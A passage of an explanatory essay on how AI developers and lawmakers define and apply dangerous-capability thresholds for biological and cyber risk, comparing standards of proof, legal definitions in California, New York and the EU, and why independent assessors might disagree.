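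The scoring can also go wrong. On one automated test, Opus 4.8 passed seven cases out of ten, while Mythos Preview, the more capable model, passed none. The company concluded that its grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach, and it does not rely on that test for its verdicts. Because it applies CB-1 protections by default, it has put more effort into new tests for CB-2. That is a sensible use of limited time, but the evidence on beginners improves more slowly as a result.

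These examples are good reasons to let people overrule a test score. However, a company that can explain away each awkward score is less bound by its own standard. Anthropic once named specific tests in its policy in advance, but has avoided doing so since October 2024, reasoning that such tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious.

### Ruling out or proving

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below both of Anthropic's limits. But the company thought it was close enough to the lower one that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards. The same result would have led to a different decision under another standard of proof.

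| Rule | Decision at a ratio of 2.53 |
|---|---|
| Act if the measured ratio is above 2.8 | No new safeguards |
| Act unless the evidence rules out a ratio above 2.8 | New safeguards |
| Act only when the evidence shows a ratio of at least 5 | No new safeguards |

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. It defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it turned on the safeguards.

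If a developer has to act unless it can rule out danger, a small trial will usually lead to safeguards, because its results can't rule out a large effect. The developer then has a reason to pay for a bigger trial. If it has to act only once danger is proven, a small trial will usually lead to no safeguards, and the developer can avoid bad news by keeping its trials small.

The precautionary standard becomes harder to use as models improve, since eventually a developer can't rule anything out. Anthropic now presumes that a strong new model is CB-1, but for Mythos 5 it decided whether the model was CB-2 on the balance of the evidence. The 2024 version of its policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It is hard to see how a model "near the border" could have met that requirement. The February 2026 rewrite moved the emphasis to arguments about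 overall risk, so a close verdict now leads to a longer explanation and, for Mythos 5, to voluntary safeguards.

Cyber evaluators can get closer to proof because they can watch a model carry out an attack. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level in September 2026. Its 2025 framework describes that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Irregular's tests alone would not have established that Astra had reached this level, since it failed the hardest of them. OpenAI had other evidence, but someone still had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

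### What the law counts

Legislators in California and New York have set much lower thresholds for harm than developers have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

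A weapon that killed 60 people would meet California's limit but would do far less harm than CB-2 requires, since COVID-19 killed millions. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a separate compliance framework covers legal definitions, but both documents define CB-1 and CB-2 the same way. According to Mowshowitz, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative to Anthropic's main policy.

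California's definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI system. A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. Götting's point about synthesis could apply here, because ten facts scattered over a hundred pages are arguably not in a substantially similar form to one clear answer.

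SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds but requires them to publish how they define and assess them. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking their published framework. This gives the companies' promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague threshold is easier to comply with than an exact one.

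New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it after agreeing to amendments that would bring it much closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes the danger in terms of capability. Companies that sign it must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, which would let more people cause harm, or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. Signatories set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also allow a margin for error. The code requires more precision than the American laws do, but it lets each company decide what counts as "significantly".

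### Would two assessors agree?

Suppose two assessors agree that a piece of evidence is three times as likely if a model is over the line as if it isn't. Before reading it, one put the chance that the model was over the line at 10% and the other at 50%. Afterwards their estimates are 25% and 75%.

| Rule | First assessor (25%) | Second assessor (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the chance is below 5% | Act | Act |
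| Act if it is more likely than not | Don't act | Act |
| Act only if the chance is above 95% | Don't act | Don't act |

They disagree only under the middle rule, which may be why Anthropic's CB-1 decisions have become routine while its CB-2 decisions need pages of explanation. Two careful people would probably both treat Mythos 5 as CB-1, because the presumption largely settles the question. They could easily reach opposite verdicts on CB-2 if one emphasised the generalists who beat the specialists and the other emphasised the critical gaps in every plan.

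Two assessors could also disagree about what a threshold's wording means. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise, but might already replace it in a few areas. An assessor who thought weapons teams usually lack expertise in those areas would have grounds to judge that the model crosses the threshold. More testing wouldn't resolve the disagreement unless the assessors first agreed which specialists count.

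Assessors can also agree with a decision without trusting the process behind it. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5. So agreement on an easy case is weak evidence that people will agree on a hard one.

Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It wants third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether their arguments are good enough. Under its current policy, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports must state publicly where they disagree with the main claims, but the company's own officers still make the decision.

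Governments could provide assessments independent of the developers. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in autumn 2026, would be well placed to do this if it could test several companies' models on the same tasks and apply one definition to all of them. At present, when Anthropic puts one model at CB-1 and OpenAI puts another at High, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the wording of the companies' thresholds.
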